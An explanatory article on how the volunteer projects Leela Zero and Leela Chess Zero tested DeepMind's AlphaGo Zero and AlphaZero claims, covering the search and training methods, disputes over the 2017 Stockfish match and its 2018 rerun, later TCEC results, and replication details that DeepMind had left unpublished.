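# Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero as independent checks on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

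## What did DeepMind claim in 2017, and what could outsiders check?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, plays Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in a preprint that December. It applies nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Both programs learned by self-play, training on games against themselves. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten every earlier version of its Go program and that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a champion chess engine.

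DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks. Volunteers rebuilt both systems as open-source projects, Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott started the chess project, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* entry.

### How a conventional engine chooses a move

For at least four decades the strongest chess programs had shared one basic design, and the Stockfish of 2017 still followed it. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), describes this design in detail. A handcrafted evaluation scores each position as a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score is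 reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first plays out any pending captures and checks.

The engine scores the positions at the ends of the lines it searches and carries those scores back to the current position, on the assumption that each side will pick its best move. Alpha-beta pruning makes this practical. If the engine has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move loses a rook to one particular reply, it can drop the second move without searching the other replies, because the opponent can always choose the one that wins the rook. Stockfish adds riskier pruning based on chess knowledge, a hash table (a memory of positions already searched), an opening book, and tables of perfect play for endings with six or fewer pieces. It examined about 70 million positions a second in DeepMind's tests.

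### How AlphaZero chooses a move, and how it learns

AlphaZero replaces the handcrafted score with a neural network that takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs, $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The network's weights, $\theta$, are the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The policy $p$ gives a probability for each move. The value $v$ estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

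Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) puts both to use. It grows a tree of positions in rounds called simulations, and the fullest account of it comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each move in a position, the tree stores the policy's probability $P$, the number of visits so far $N$, and the average value $Q$ of the positions that the search has reached through that move. A simulation starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the largest

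$$Q + c_{\text{puct}} \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ is the combined number of visits to all the moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have led to good results so far in the search. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move is visited more often. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the balance between the two terms. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network on that position once and includes the resulting value in the average for each move along the path.

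During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Each move's share of the visits became its probability in a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. A setting called temperature controlled how the program picked a move from $\pi$. At a temperature of 1, it played each move with probability equal to its share of visits, and near 0 it always played the most-visited move.

This search is slow, examining about 80,000 positions a second in chess. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues argued that the network compensates by steering the search towards promising lines. They also argued that averaging suits a neural network because errors in single evaluations tend to cancel, whereas a conventional search passes the largest error up to the root of the search tree. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate the effect of averaging.

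Training starts from random weights, so the first games are close to random play. The program plays both sides and runs a search for every move, with some random noise in the policy at the current position so that any move may get a try. It stores each position with its search probabilities $\pi$ and, when the game ends, the result $z$. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

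The first term is the squared difference between the game's result and the network's estimate. If the network gave a position +0.5 and the player to move lost, the term is 2.25; if the game was drawn, it is 0.25. The second term is smallest when the policy matches the search probabilities. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

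Self-play training can improve the program because the search usually picks better moves than the policy alone. Training the policy to imitate the search gives the next search a better starting point, and the value estimate learns from the results of better games. It was less clear why training did not collapse. Self-play had a reputation for cycling through strategies, as programs forgot how to beat ones they no longer met. When readers on Reddit asked about this in October 2017, David Silver, the lead author, said the search improves the policy so much at each step that simple updates suffice. One questioner objected that the paper contained no experiment to support this.

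AlphaZero is a simplified AlphaGo Zero, and the two differ in ways that mattered to anyone copying them:

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero (preprint) |
|---|---|---|
| What the value estimates | The chance of winning | The expected result, draws included |
| Board symmetries | Uses all eight rotations and reflections, in training and in search | Uses none |
| Who plays the training games | The best network so far; a challenger takes over if it wins more than 55% of a 400-game test | The latest network, with no test |
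| Search settings | DeepMind tuned them on Go | The same settings for all three games, apart from the noise |
| Simulations per move in training | 1,600 | 800 |

### What "tabula rasa" meant

DeepMind described the learning as *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate. The preprint lists the knowledge that AlphaZero did have, and this list is the fairest definition of the term. AlphaZero had the complete rules, which the search needs to generate positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. Its inputs and outputs matched the shape of the board. For chess, the input was a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, including castling rights and repetition counts, and the output covered 4,672 conceivable moves. DeepMind scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. It also capped the length of games and counted chess and shogi games that ran past the cap as draws.

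AlphaZero used no human games, piece values, opening books or endgame tables, but it still depended on human design choices. DeepMind's researchers took the network's architecture from work on image recognition and carried over search settings that they had optimised for Go. The preprint's description of a blank slate applies only to knowledge of how to play well.

### Elo ratings

Nearly all the evidence about these programs comes as Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting half a point, is

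$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Only the difference matters, and a lead of 200 points predicts about 76%. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish makes a convenient example. It won 28 games and drew 72, for a score of 64 out of 100. Running the formula backwards, $400 \log_{10}(0.64/0.36)$ comes to 100 points, which is also the figure in *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computer-science blog by a researcher who models chess ratings. (Both DeepMind papers print the formula with $e$ where the 10 should be. That version would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%, yet the AlphaGo Zero paper itself equates such a lead with 75%.)

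In its papers, DeepMind warned of two problems that affect later rating comparisons. Draws are so common in high-level chess that they compress the rating scale, so a 100-point gap in chess is not equivalent to a 100-point gap in Go. Ratings also become unrealistically high when a program plays mostly against other versions of itself, so Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they rated AlphaGo Zero. On that scale, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, and its network alone, playing the policy's top move without search, was rated 3,055.

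### Five separate claims

Press coverage ran DeepMind's results together. A replication has to pull them apart:

1. *The method learns from random play.* The preprint's rating curves climb from random weights in all three games. The AlphaGo Zero paper adds a direct comparison with a network of the same design that learned from human games. The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better (54% against 49%), yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.
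2. *It needs no knowledge beyond the rules*, in the sense of the preprint's list.
3. *One algorithm serves several games.* DeepMind trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings. The shogi program beat the champion engine Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. The Go program beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40.
4. *The chess program passed Stockfish after four hours of training.* This comes from rating games at one second per move, not from the match.
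5. *The finished chess program is stronger than Stockfish in a match.* This is the 28–0 result with 72 draws, at one minute per move and under conditions that one of Stockfish's original developers criticised.

Some of these claims could be false without affecting the others. A poorly configured Stockfish would weaken both comparisons with Stockfish but not the claims about learning. Chess knowledge hidden in the code would disprove the claim that AlphaZero was given only the rules, but it would not change the match score.

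### Four hours on 5,000 chips

The four-hour figure was the most widely repeated, but it is nearly meaningless without the hardware used. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own chips for neural networks) to play the training games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, Science, December 2018) gives the number of second-generation TPUs as 16. During the full nine-hour chess run, the program played 44 million games, about 1,360 per second, and the network went through 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. The program overtook Stockfish at about step 300,000.

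Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The whole run would take one chip about five years. Jose Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, made the same point in December 2017, and The Register's *Checkmate* reported his figure of roughly two years. A first-generation TPU runs a network about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card, by the Science paper's estimate. A group with fifty such cards might therefore match DeepMind's four hours in about seventeen days, if nothing went wrong. Games and training steps are better measures of training because they don't depend on the number of chips. AlphaZero needed about 19 million games to reach Stockfish's level, if the games came at an even rate.

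### What DeepMind published and what it kept

The preprint gave the method in prose and equations, the network's inputs and outputs, the main settings, the match scores, and the moves of ten games against Stockfish, all won by AlphaZero. For Go, DeepMind (2017) offered AlphaGo Zero games for download with its October announcement. DeepMind withheld the code, the weights and the other ninety games of the chess match, including all 72 draws. When a reader on Reddit asked about open-sourcing AlphaGo, Silver replied that it was "a prohibitively intricate codebase". DeepMind told The Register that it could not comment on criticism of AlphaZero while the work was under peer review.

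The Science paper, published a year later, included pseudocode in its supplement, and DeepMind's accompanying post, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), linked to 210 chess games and 100 shogi games. DeepMind later added a reimplementation of AlphaZero to its public OpenSpiel library, as Birchfield noted on a computer-chess forum in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. The people who began rebuilding the programs in late 2017 had none of this when they started.

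Ten games are very little evidence. Software that rates players from the quality of their moves was run on them for *Truth From Zero?*, but the post left out the results. The explanation given to a reader was that over nine or ten games the method typically has an error of 200 Elo points or more either way, twice the gap that the match implied. DeepMind had also hand-picked these games.

If DeepMind had published the weights, outsiders could have tested AlphaZero's playing strength. It played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, so anyone with the weights, a compatible program and a few good graphics cards could have run a rematch against Stockfish on terms they thought fair. But they couldn't have used the weights to check whether AlphaZero started from random play with only the rules, because a trained network contains no record of its training. Outsiders could check that claim only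 by repeating the training.

Two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer of Go and chess engines, estimated how long it would take to repeat its self-play games on one consumer graphics card. In *Zero performance*, a message to a computer-Go mailing list, Pascutto (2017) reported rebuilding the network from the paper and timing it on a GTX 1080 Ti, then among the best such cards. One self-play move would take 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for DeepMind. Guessing 200 moves per game, Pascutto calculated that the 29 million games behind the strongest AlphaGo Zero would take about 1,700 years, and wrote, "Someone please tell me I missed a factor of 100." Pascutto could not tell how much of the difference came from DeepMind's hardware, because the paper gave the number of processors that trained the network (64) but not the number of machines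 that played the games.

Nobody found one, though others on the list suggested starting with a smaller network and shorter searches. Pascutto wrote the program anyway. The public description of Leela Zero calls it a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of the published system. It also includes a warning that the weights are missing, the same figure of 1,700 years, and a request for help from readers with a graphics card.

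## Was the match against Stockfish fair, and did later matches bear it out?

DeepMind ran the 2017 chess match in private, chose the settings for both sides, and did not contact Stockfish's developers beforehand. AlphaZero won 25 games and drew 25 with White, and won 3 and drew 47 with Black.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, replied in a statement to Chess.com, which Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad called the score "not particularly meaningful" and expected many more draws under normal conditions. He objected that the match allowed a fixed minute for every move and used a year-old version of Stockfish, with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and a hash table far too small for them. He also thought that AlphaZero could have played better with more work, called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", and accepted that both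 programs were superhuman.

### How much did each handicap cost?

Stockfish normally has a time limit for the whole game, and its code looks for critical positions where it should think longer. In this match it had exactly one minute per move, so it spent as long on an obvious recapture as on the move that decided the game. Romstad said this makes Stockfish significantly weaker, but he did not say by how much. But AlphaZero played under the same fixed clock and might also have gained from a flexible one. Kai Laskos, who regularly tests engines and posts the results on the TalkChess forum, found the objection "a bit silly for a 28-0 score" (Laskos, in *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs*).

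The size of the hash table caused the longest argument. The table stores positions already searched and lets Stockfish's threads share their findings. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish searched 4.2 billion positions in the minute it had for each move. An entry takes about 10 bytes, so the 1 GB table held about 100 million entries, or one for every 42 positions searched. Gary Linscott, who soon afterwards started Leela Chess Zero, did this calculation in Lejeune's thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*. New entries would overwrite the whole table about once a second. Linscott called the setting "a pretty serious error" and suggested 32 or 64 GB.

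The chess programmer H. G. Muller disagreed about how much the table's size weakened Stockfish. Many of those 4.2 billion positions are repeats, and the search never needs most of the others again. In Muller's experience, an engine slows down only when the positions outnumber the table's slots by more than ten to one, and each halving of the table beyond that point lowers the engine's rating by 5 to 8 Elo. DeepMind's setting was about two halvings past that point, a loss of 10 to 16 Elo. In *Alpha Zero*, a discussion started by BB+, another programmer, Mark Lefler, guessed that the loss was 50 Elo, because an overloaded table should do more harm when 64 threads depend on it.

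Laskos measured the effect of a small hash table in January 2018 by playing Stockfish against itself at three seconds per move on one thread. Over 1,000 games, a copy with a 128 MB table beat a copy with a 1 MB table by 189 wins to 66, or 43 Elo (Laskos, in *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*). Laskos expected a smaller effect in DeepMind's match, since any improvement counts for less when both sides think for longer. Another 1,000-game test, in *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, found a difference of only 11 Elo, but it stopped both copies at the same search depth and did not count the 24% longer that the copy with the small table took to reach it. The small table therefore probably weakened Stockfish by a few tens of Elo, although neither test used 64 threads.

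The program's age was a simpler issue. Lejeune and Lefler both said the newest development version was about 40 Elo stronger than Stockfish 8. Muller replied that version 8 was the obvious choice for DeepMind because it was the latest official release and the reigning champion of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a public tournament that ends in a 100-game final.

Stockfish also played without an opening book. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" for this reason, though he doubted that a book would have changed the winner (Klein, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*). Larry Kaufman, the chess consultant for the rival engine Komodo, argued that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training. In *The AI of Google Learns Chess and Defeats Stockfish* (2018), the grandmaster Miguel Illescas pointed to a published game in which Stockfish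 missed a standard book move. In a well-known line of the Queen's Indian Defence, any book has Black free the position by pushing a pawn to d5 on move 11. Stockfish moved a bishop to f6 instead, and Illescas judged its position strategically lost after White's next move.

Adam Hair's *Stockfish Handicap Test* tested the handicaps together by playing a full-strength copy of a Stockfish derivative against a copy restricted roughly as DeepMind had restricted Stockfish. The full-strength copy had an opening book, endgame tables, a normal clock and ample hash memory. It won 23 games, drew 77 and lost none, a lead of 85 Elo, plus or minus about 31. Hair's breakdown by opening shows that the book led the full-strength copy into the same opening family in all 50 of its games with White, which produced 21 of its 23 wins. With Black it scored only 52%. Much of the 85 Elo may therefore reflect one good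 opening choice against one particular opponent, although some forum members took the result as proof that a full-strength Stockfish was AlphaZero's equal.

Laskos ran a similar test, replacing AlphaZero with a copy of Stockfish that had four times as long per move. It beat an ordinary copy by 19 wins to 1, with 20 draws. When the ordinary copy had an opening book, a normal clock and endgame tables, the score narrowed to 3 wins to 2, with 35 draws. Laskos noted that the book's compilers had built it to beat Stockfish, which probably exaggerated the change.

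These results make it plausible that the handicaps were worth about as much as the 100-point gap. They don't show that a full-strength Stockfish would have matched AlphaZero, because they all come from Stockfish playing itself. An improvement that gains 40 Elo against a near-copy may gain much less against an opponent that exploits a weakness both versions share.

No change of settings could fix the difference in hardware. Nakamura said that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like a laptop, but AlphaZero played on a single machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish ran 64 threads on a machine much more powerful than a laptop. BB+, who works in computational mathematics, made a better case. He estimated that the TPUs could do at least 50 to 100 times as many operations per second as Stockfish's processors, and guessed that a hundredfold advantage was worth at least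 200 Elo. Muller replied that the chips were comparable in size and probably in power use, and that Stockfish would run far slower on a TPU, if it ran at all. BB+ agreed that electricity was the most sensible measure and put the TPUs at about 300 watts, similar to Stockfish's machine, which would make the match roughly even despite AlphaZero's large advantage in operations per second.

### DeepMind's rerun

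DeepMind answered a year later in the Science paper with 1,000 new games, played at three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move so that both programs could manage their own time. Stockfish 8 ran 44 threads on 44 processor cores, the configuration used in the 2016 TCEC final according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It also had 32 GB of hash and endgame tables, as Chess.com reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

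With the larger table, the hash objection no longer applies. In a 60-move game, each side has about 195 seconds per move. At the 60 million positions a second that DeepMind now reported, Stockfish would search 11.7 billion positions per move, with 3.2 billion slots in its hash table. The ratio of positions to slots falls from 42 to under 4, well below the ten at which Muller expected any loss.

Converting the scores to Elo gives the following:

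| Match | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | AlphaZero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, one minute per move | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 2018 rerun, from the starting position | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57.5% | 52 |
| 2018, TCEC openings, published games | 17 | 75 | 8 | 54.5% | 31 |
| 2018, TCEC openings, all games | 976 | 3,630 | 394 | 55.8% | about 40 |

A widely read article on the chess-news site ChessBase, Albert Silver's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018), wrongly gave AlphaZero's lead in the rerun as "+104 Elo". A lead of 104 would have required about 645 points out of 1,000, but AlphaZero scored 574.5, as McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good*.

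AlphaZero's lead roughly halved once Stockfish had proper conditions. The handicaps may not explain the whole drop, since longer thinking time also produces more draws. But the critics were right that the 2017 score overstated AlphaZero's advantage.

DeepMind added several matches to address particular complaints. In one, AlphaZero played the January 2018 development version of Stockfish and again won by a large margin. A reader in *Alphazero news* (2018), a long TalkChess thread about the paper, pointed out that the margin was about the same as against Stockfish 8, although the newer version was roughly 30 Elo stronger by conventional measures. This is the best available evidence on whether Stockfish's gains against itself carry over to AlphaZero, and it suggests that using a year-old version in the original match had made little difference.

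In another match, Stockfish used Cerebellum, an opening book generated with Stockfish. Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team who answered questions in the thread, said that critics would have found a bad line in any book, so DeepMind picked a book that Stockfish had produced (Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019)). A book that always gives the same move leads to the same game every time, so AlphaZero chose at random among opening moves that it rated within one percentage point of its best. Oddly, Stockfish both won and lost more often with White when it used the book. A reader estimated from the paper's chart that its wins with White rose from about 1% to 9%, and its losses from about 4% to 18%. Laskos objected that DeepMind had used only the book's top moves, so AlphaZero could stay close to the lines it had trained on most. A book with varied moves would have been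 a harder test.

The main match had the same weakness, because all 1,000 games began from the normal starting position. Lai defended this as "more scientifically pure", since forced openings may include positions that neither engine would ever choose. But he also said that the games had not been very diverse. Laskos could not see how anyone could take 1,000 games from one position very seriously.

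The matches from TCEC openings are therefore the most informative. DeepMind played each of the 50 openings from the 2016 final 100 times, with AlphaZero taking each colour 50 times. It published 100 of these games, the 17–8 sample in the table. Dariusz Orzechowski read the full results off a figure in the paper's supplement and posted them in *Alphazero news*. AlphaZero won more of the 5,000 games than Stockfish, but with Black it lost 380 and won 203. Stockfish came out ahead in 8 of the 50 openings, and in one opening AlphaZero lost 46 of its 50 games with Black. According to the Science paper, both engines rate many of these openings as unbalanced. Without the seven openings that favoured AlphaZero most, Orzechowski put its lead at 26 Elo.

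DeepMind also cut AlphaZero's thinking time while leaving Stockfish's unchanged. McGourty reported that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time but lost with a thirtieth. This weakens the hardware objection, since AlphaZero had much speed to spare, but it does not eliminate BB+'s hundredfold gap. Albert Silver's point was more telling. He noted that a $1,200 gaming card performed almost identically to the Titan V, the card DeepMind compared to a TPU, so a keen amateur could afford a machine like the one AlphaZero used in the match.

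The rerun met the objections about the clock, the hash table, the endgame tables and the old version, and partly met the one about the book. But DeepMind had again organised, played and reported the match alone, so that objection remained. One forum member said that many people would never be satisfied with in-house testing, and asked for the code and networks. Matthew Lai (2018), in *Alphazero news*, replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's systems, that releasing it would be a lot of work for little scientific value, and that the published algorithms were enough for others to replicate it.

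### What a public engine added

The volunteers' engine, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), entered TCEC's lowest division in April 2018 and finished last, with 1 win, 2 draws and 25 losses. Its only win came when the opposing program crashed. By December it was among the strongest engines in the world, and Laskos could use it to run the experiment that DeepMind's secrecy had prevented.

The comparison has to allow for hardware, which Lc0's users did with the "Leela ratio". This is the neural engine's search speed divided by Stockfish's, scaled so that AlphaZero's match conditions equal 1. AlphaZero searched about one position for every 1,000 of Stockfish's, so a ratio of 2.5 means about one for every 400. At that ratio, with ordinary openings, Lc0 beat Stockfish 8 heavily, with results similar to AlphaZero's, and lost narrowly to the new Stockfish 10 (Laskos, in *Alphazero news* (2018)).

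Lc0, an open program of the same kind as AlphaZero, could beat Stockfish 8 by a similar margin on a home computer, so the reported result no longer depended on DeepMind's word alone. But Lc0 needed two and a half times AlphaZero's relative speed to do this, so it was still well behind. Stockfish 10, which people could download in December 2018, was probably about as strong as the AlphaZero of the paper. Laskos guessed that the two were close when playing from TCEC openings, perhaps with Stockfish 10 slightly ahead, but cautioned in *Alphazero news* that neural engines do not fit the Elo model well when they play conventional ones.

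Laskos also found that Lc0 did very poorly when only Stockfish had an opening book. Lai asked whether the games had been long enough for Lc0 to find good opening moves by itself, and Laskos admitted they had not.

### Lc0 in public tournaments

The TCEC finals put Lc0 against current versions of Stockfish under an independent organiser, in games that anyone could watch. A specialist, Jeroen Noomen, chose the openings for the Season 14 final. In these finals the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so an unbalanced opening favours neither engine. The hardware was still unequal, with Stockfish running on conventional processors and Lc0 on graphics cards.

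In Season 14, which ended in February 2019, Lc0 lost by one point, 49.5–50.5. In game 65, Lc0 had a won endgame but could not find the win, and the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. Under the previous season's rules, the organisers would have stopped the game and awarded Lc0 the win, which would have tied the match. In the next game, the connection to Lc0's graphics cards failed twice, and Stockfish won on the third attempt.

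Lc0 won the Season 15 final by 53.5–46.5, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws. With 21% of games decisive and a score 3.5 points above even, the standard error of the total is

$$\sqrt{100\left(\frac{0.21}{4} - 0.035^2\right)} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

Lc0 therefore finished about 1.5 standard errors above an even score. Two equally strong engines would produce a split of 14–7 or wider, in either direction, nearly one time in five. Lc0 won the title, but the match is weak evidence that it was the stronger engine.

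Lc0 missed the Season 16 final, where Stockfish beat AllieStein, a neural engine that combined a different search with a network trained on other engines' games. Stockfish won 14 games and lost 5, and some of the openings Noomen chose came from the AlphaZero matches, according to *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Lc0 regained the title in Season 17 by 52.5–47.5, winning six of the last ten games, and lost it in Season 18. Lc0 scored 202 points out of 400 against Stockfish in its four finals through Season 18, which is too close to even to show that either engine was stronger.

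Then Stockfish changed. In 2020 its developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates the positions at the ends of its search lines. It is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, so Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search. Lc0 has lost every final against Stockfish since:

| TCEC season | Lc0 – Stockfish | Lc0's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | 49.5 – 50.5 | −3 |
| 15 (2019) | 53.5 – 46.5 | +24 |
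| 17 (2020) | 52.5 – 47.5 | +17 |
| 18 (2020) | 46.5 – 53.5 | −24 |
| 19 (2020), first with NNUE | 45.5 – 54.5 | −31 |
| 20 (2020) | 47 – 53 | −21 |
| 21 (2021) | 44 – 56 | −42 |
| 23 (2022) | 41.5 – 58.5 | −60 |
| 24 (2023) | 48 – 52 | −14 |
| 25 (2023) | 48 – 52 | −14 |
| 26 (2024) | 43 – 57 | −49 |
| 27 (2025) | 41.5 – 58.5 | −60 |

The results from Season 19 onwards provide little evidence for or against the 2017 claim, which compared a self-taught network with an evaluation written by people. Stockfish now has its own network, and Lc0 no longer trains purely by self-play. AlphaZero has never played Lc0, so *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) relies on DeepMind's published results when it reports that Lc0 surpassed AlphaZero's strength in 2020.

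Lc0 has still won some events since 2020, including the 2023 TCEC Cup, where it beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5. It finished second again in TCEC's Season 28, in 2025. But its standing has slipped over the past year. In Season 29, in 2026, it came third in the top division and missed the final. In Chess.com's 2026 championships, it finished fifth at rapid chess and ninth at bullet, the fastest format.

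## Did the published method work when volunteers followed it?

Pascutto released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero and six weeks before the chess preprint appeared, so it did not begin as a response to the disputed chess match. Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero after the match, on 9 January 2018, as a port of Pascutto's program from Go to chess.

In *Announcing lczero*, Linscott (2018) called it exciting that such a different kind of engine could compete, and added, "we need a public version of this." Linscott also wanted to learn about reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes self-play. Linscott told ChessBase's Albert Silver in April 2018 that a first attempt with a co-worker had produced far too few games.

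Pascutto had started Leela Zero to repeat DeepMind's work in public, and kept to tabula rasa training. In the thread about the chess project, Pascutto listed some obvious shortcuts, such as starting from Stockfish's games or giving the network information about attacks and pawn structure, but Leela Zero used nothing of the kind. Pascutto did not think DeepMind's approach was necessarily the best, and saw hints in the AlphaGo Zero paper that it wasn't, but followed it to avoid "endless discussions" about which improvements to adopt. Stockfish's developers can test every small change by playing thousands of quick games, but nobody could repeat months of training for each suggestion.

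This made Leela Zero a close test of the published method. The Leela Zero README mentions one deliberate change to the network's inputs. AlphaGo Zero's network receives a grid filled with ones when Black is to move and with zeros when White is. The network also treats points beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so the edge shows up in this grid as a border between ones and zeros only when Black is to move. Pascutto added a second grid, filled with ones when White is to move, so that the network can detect the edge equally well for both players.

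### Training on volunteers' computers

Most of the computing in this method goes into self-play games, which separate computers can play independently. A volunteer's computer downloads the current network, plays games against itself and uploads them. When enough games have arrived, the project's training machine adjusts the network to better predict the games' moves and results, and the server sends out the new version. In October 2018, Lc0 used 32,000 games for each update, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018).

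Pascutto's estimate of 1,700 years was for a single graphics card. More than 500 machines generally took part in Leela Zero. If each had matched that card, they would have needed about three and a half years.

Both projects also saved time by starting with a small network, which produces games faster but stops improving sooner. Programmers describe a network's size by the number of blocks (groups of consecutive layers) and the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer. Leela Zero's first network, in November 2017, had one layer with eight filters. By April 2018, Leela Zero was using 15 blocks of 192 filters, and its last network, in February 2021, had 40 blocks of 256, the same as the largest AlphaGo Zero. Lc0 grew from 6 blocks of 64 filters to 20 blocks of 256, the size of AlphaZero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

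Both programs played terribly at first. In early Go games, one player would pass even though the other could then pass too and win immediately. In a chess game that Linscott posted on 10 January, White moved its king up the board and was checkmated on move eight. When a reader asked how the search could miss a mate in one, Linscott replied in *Announcing lczero* that the program looked at only 800 positions per move and might never examine a move that the network rated as unlikely.

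A few days later, the chess program was playing sensible openings, which it had learned from Stockfish. The developers had trained this network on games between copies of Stockfish that used an opening book, to debug the training and search code first. At least one forum member took the openings as proof that the program had started to learn. Pascutto explained in *Announcing lczero* that the network remembered the book's moves and had not invented them. The self-play training that followed began again from random weights.

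By late April 2018, Lc0 had played 8.2 million training games. Linscott put its rating between 2,600 and 2,800 against other engines, compared with about 3,300 for Stockfish, and said significant bugs had hurt the training. The first series of strong networks, called Test10, trained on roughly 52 million games, more than AlphaZero's 44 million. It improved little after late August.

### What the preprint left out

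The volunteers had to guess or work out several details. Linscott told Albert Silver about a "critical change" to the part of the network that produces the policy. Chess needed a different number of layers there, and the preprint didn't mention it. The developers found this one themselves. They learned about four others only in December 2018, when DeepMind published the Science paper with pseudocode and Matthew Lai answered questions on TalkChess:

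| Detail | What Lc0 had used | What DeepMind had used |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant, $c_{\text{puct}}$ | 5.0 in its latest runs | About half that, on the same scale |
| Value of a move the search has not yet tried | An estimate based on the current position | A loss |
| Range of values in the search | −1 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Random choice among moves in training games | Throughout the game | Only in the first 30 half-moves |

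If the exploration constant is too low, the search misses good moves, and if it is too high, the search examines too many moves to look far ahead. Lc0's developers came to think that Test10's value was too low, so they raised it to 5.0 for the next run, Test20, which "had never really worked", according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December*.

The correct constant also depended on the range of values in the search, which the volunteers had wrong. The preprint gives values from −1 to +1, but Lai explained in *Alphazero news* that DeepMind used this scale only to train the network and converted every value to a scale from 0 to 1 for the search. This conversion halves the differences between moves, so the constant has to halve as well to keep the same balance. DeepMind's pseudocode starts the constant at 1.25, which corresponds to 2.5 on Lc0's scale (Lc0's developers reported it as 2.4).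 Pascutto had originally assumed the correct range, 0 to 1, because older papers on tree search used it, but the developers changed it to −1 to +1 after others pointed to the preprint.

The range also changes what a zero means. In DeepMind's program, a move starts with a value of 0 until the search tries it. On a scale from −1 to +1 that would be a draw, but on DeepMind's scale it is a loss. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a position is level, with a value of 0.5 on DeepMind's scale, and the first 100 simulations have all gone to one move to which the policy gives 50%. The search formula gives that move about 0.56. An untried move with a policy probability of 1% gets an exploration bonus of

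$$1.25 \times 0.01 \times \frac{\sqrt{100}}{1 + 0} = 0.125$$

If untried moves count as draws, this move scores 0.625 and the search tries it next. If they count as losses, it scores only 0.125 and would still be untried after the 800 simulations of a training search. DeepMind's search counts them as losses, so it concentrates on far fewer moves.

Lai said in *Alphazero news* that the team had tried other starting values and that scoring untried moves as losses seemed to work best, because most positions have only a few good moves and the rest are about as bad as passing. Pascutto thought this explained why a workaround had helped the Leela programs. Both programs valued an untried move slightly below the current position, which was a step towards DeepMind's rule.

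### Temperature and drawn endgames

The most damaging mistake was in the temperature, which sets how randomly the program chooses its moves. Some randomness in the training games is useful because it varies the openings. But the same randomness late in a game causes blunders, and the network learns from the results.

Suppose one side is a pawn up in an endgame that should be a draw. The defender has to find 40 accurate moves, and each time there is a 5% chance that random move selection picks a losing blunder. The defender survives all 40 with probability $0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$, so the stronger side wins 87% of these training games. The network learns to predict the average result, so its evaluation of this drawn endgame will be about +0.87, on a scale where a draw is 0 and a win is +1.

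This prediction is correct for the training games but badly wrong against an opponent that always plays its best move. An engine that relies on it may give up a real advantage to reach an endgame it cannot win. Pascutto described this problem in *Alphazero news*, explaining that Lc0 evaluated theoretically drawn endgames as winnable because one side eventually blundered in training.

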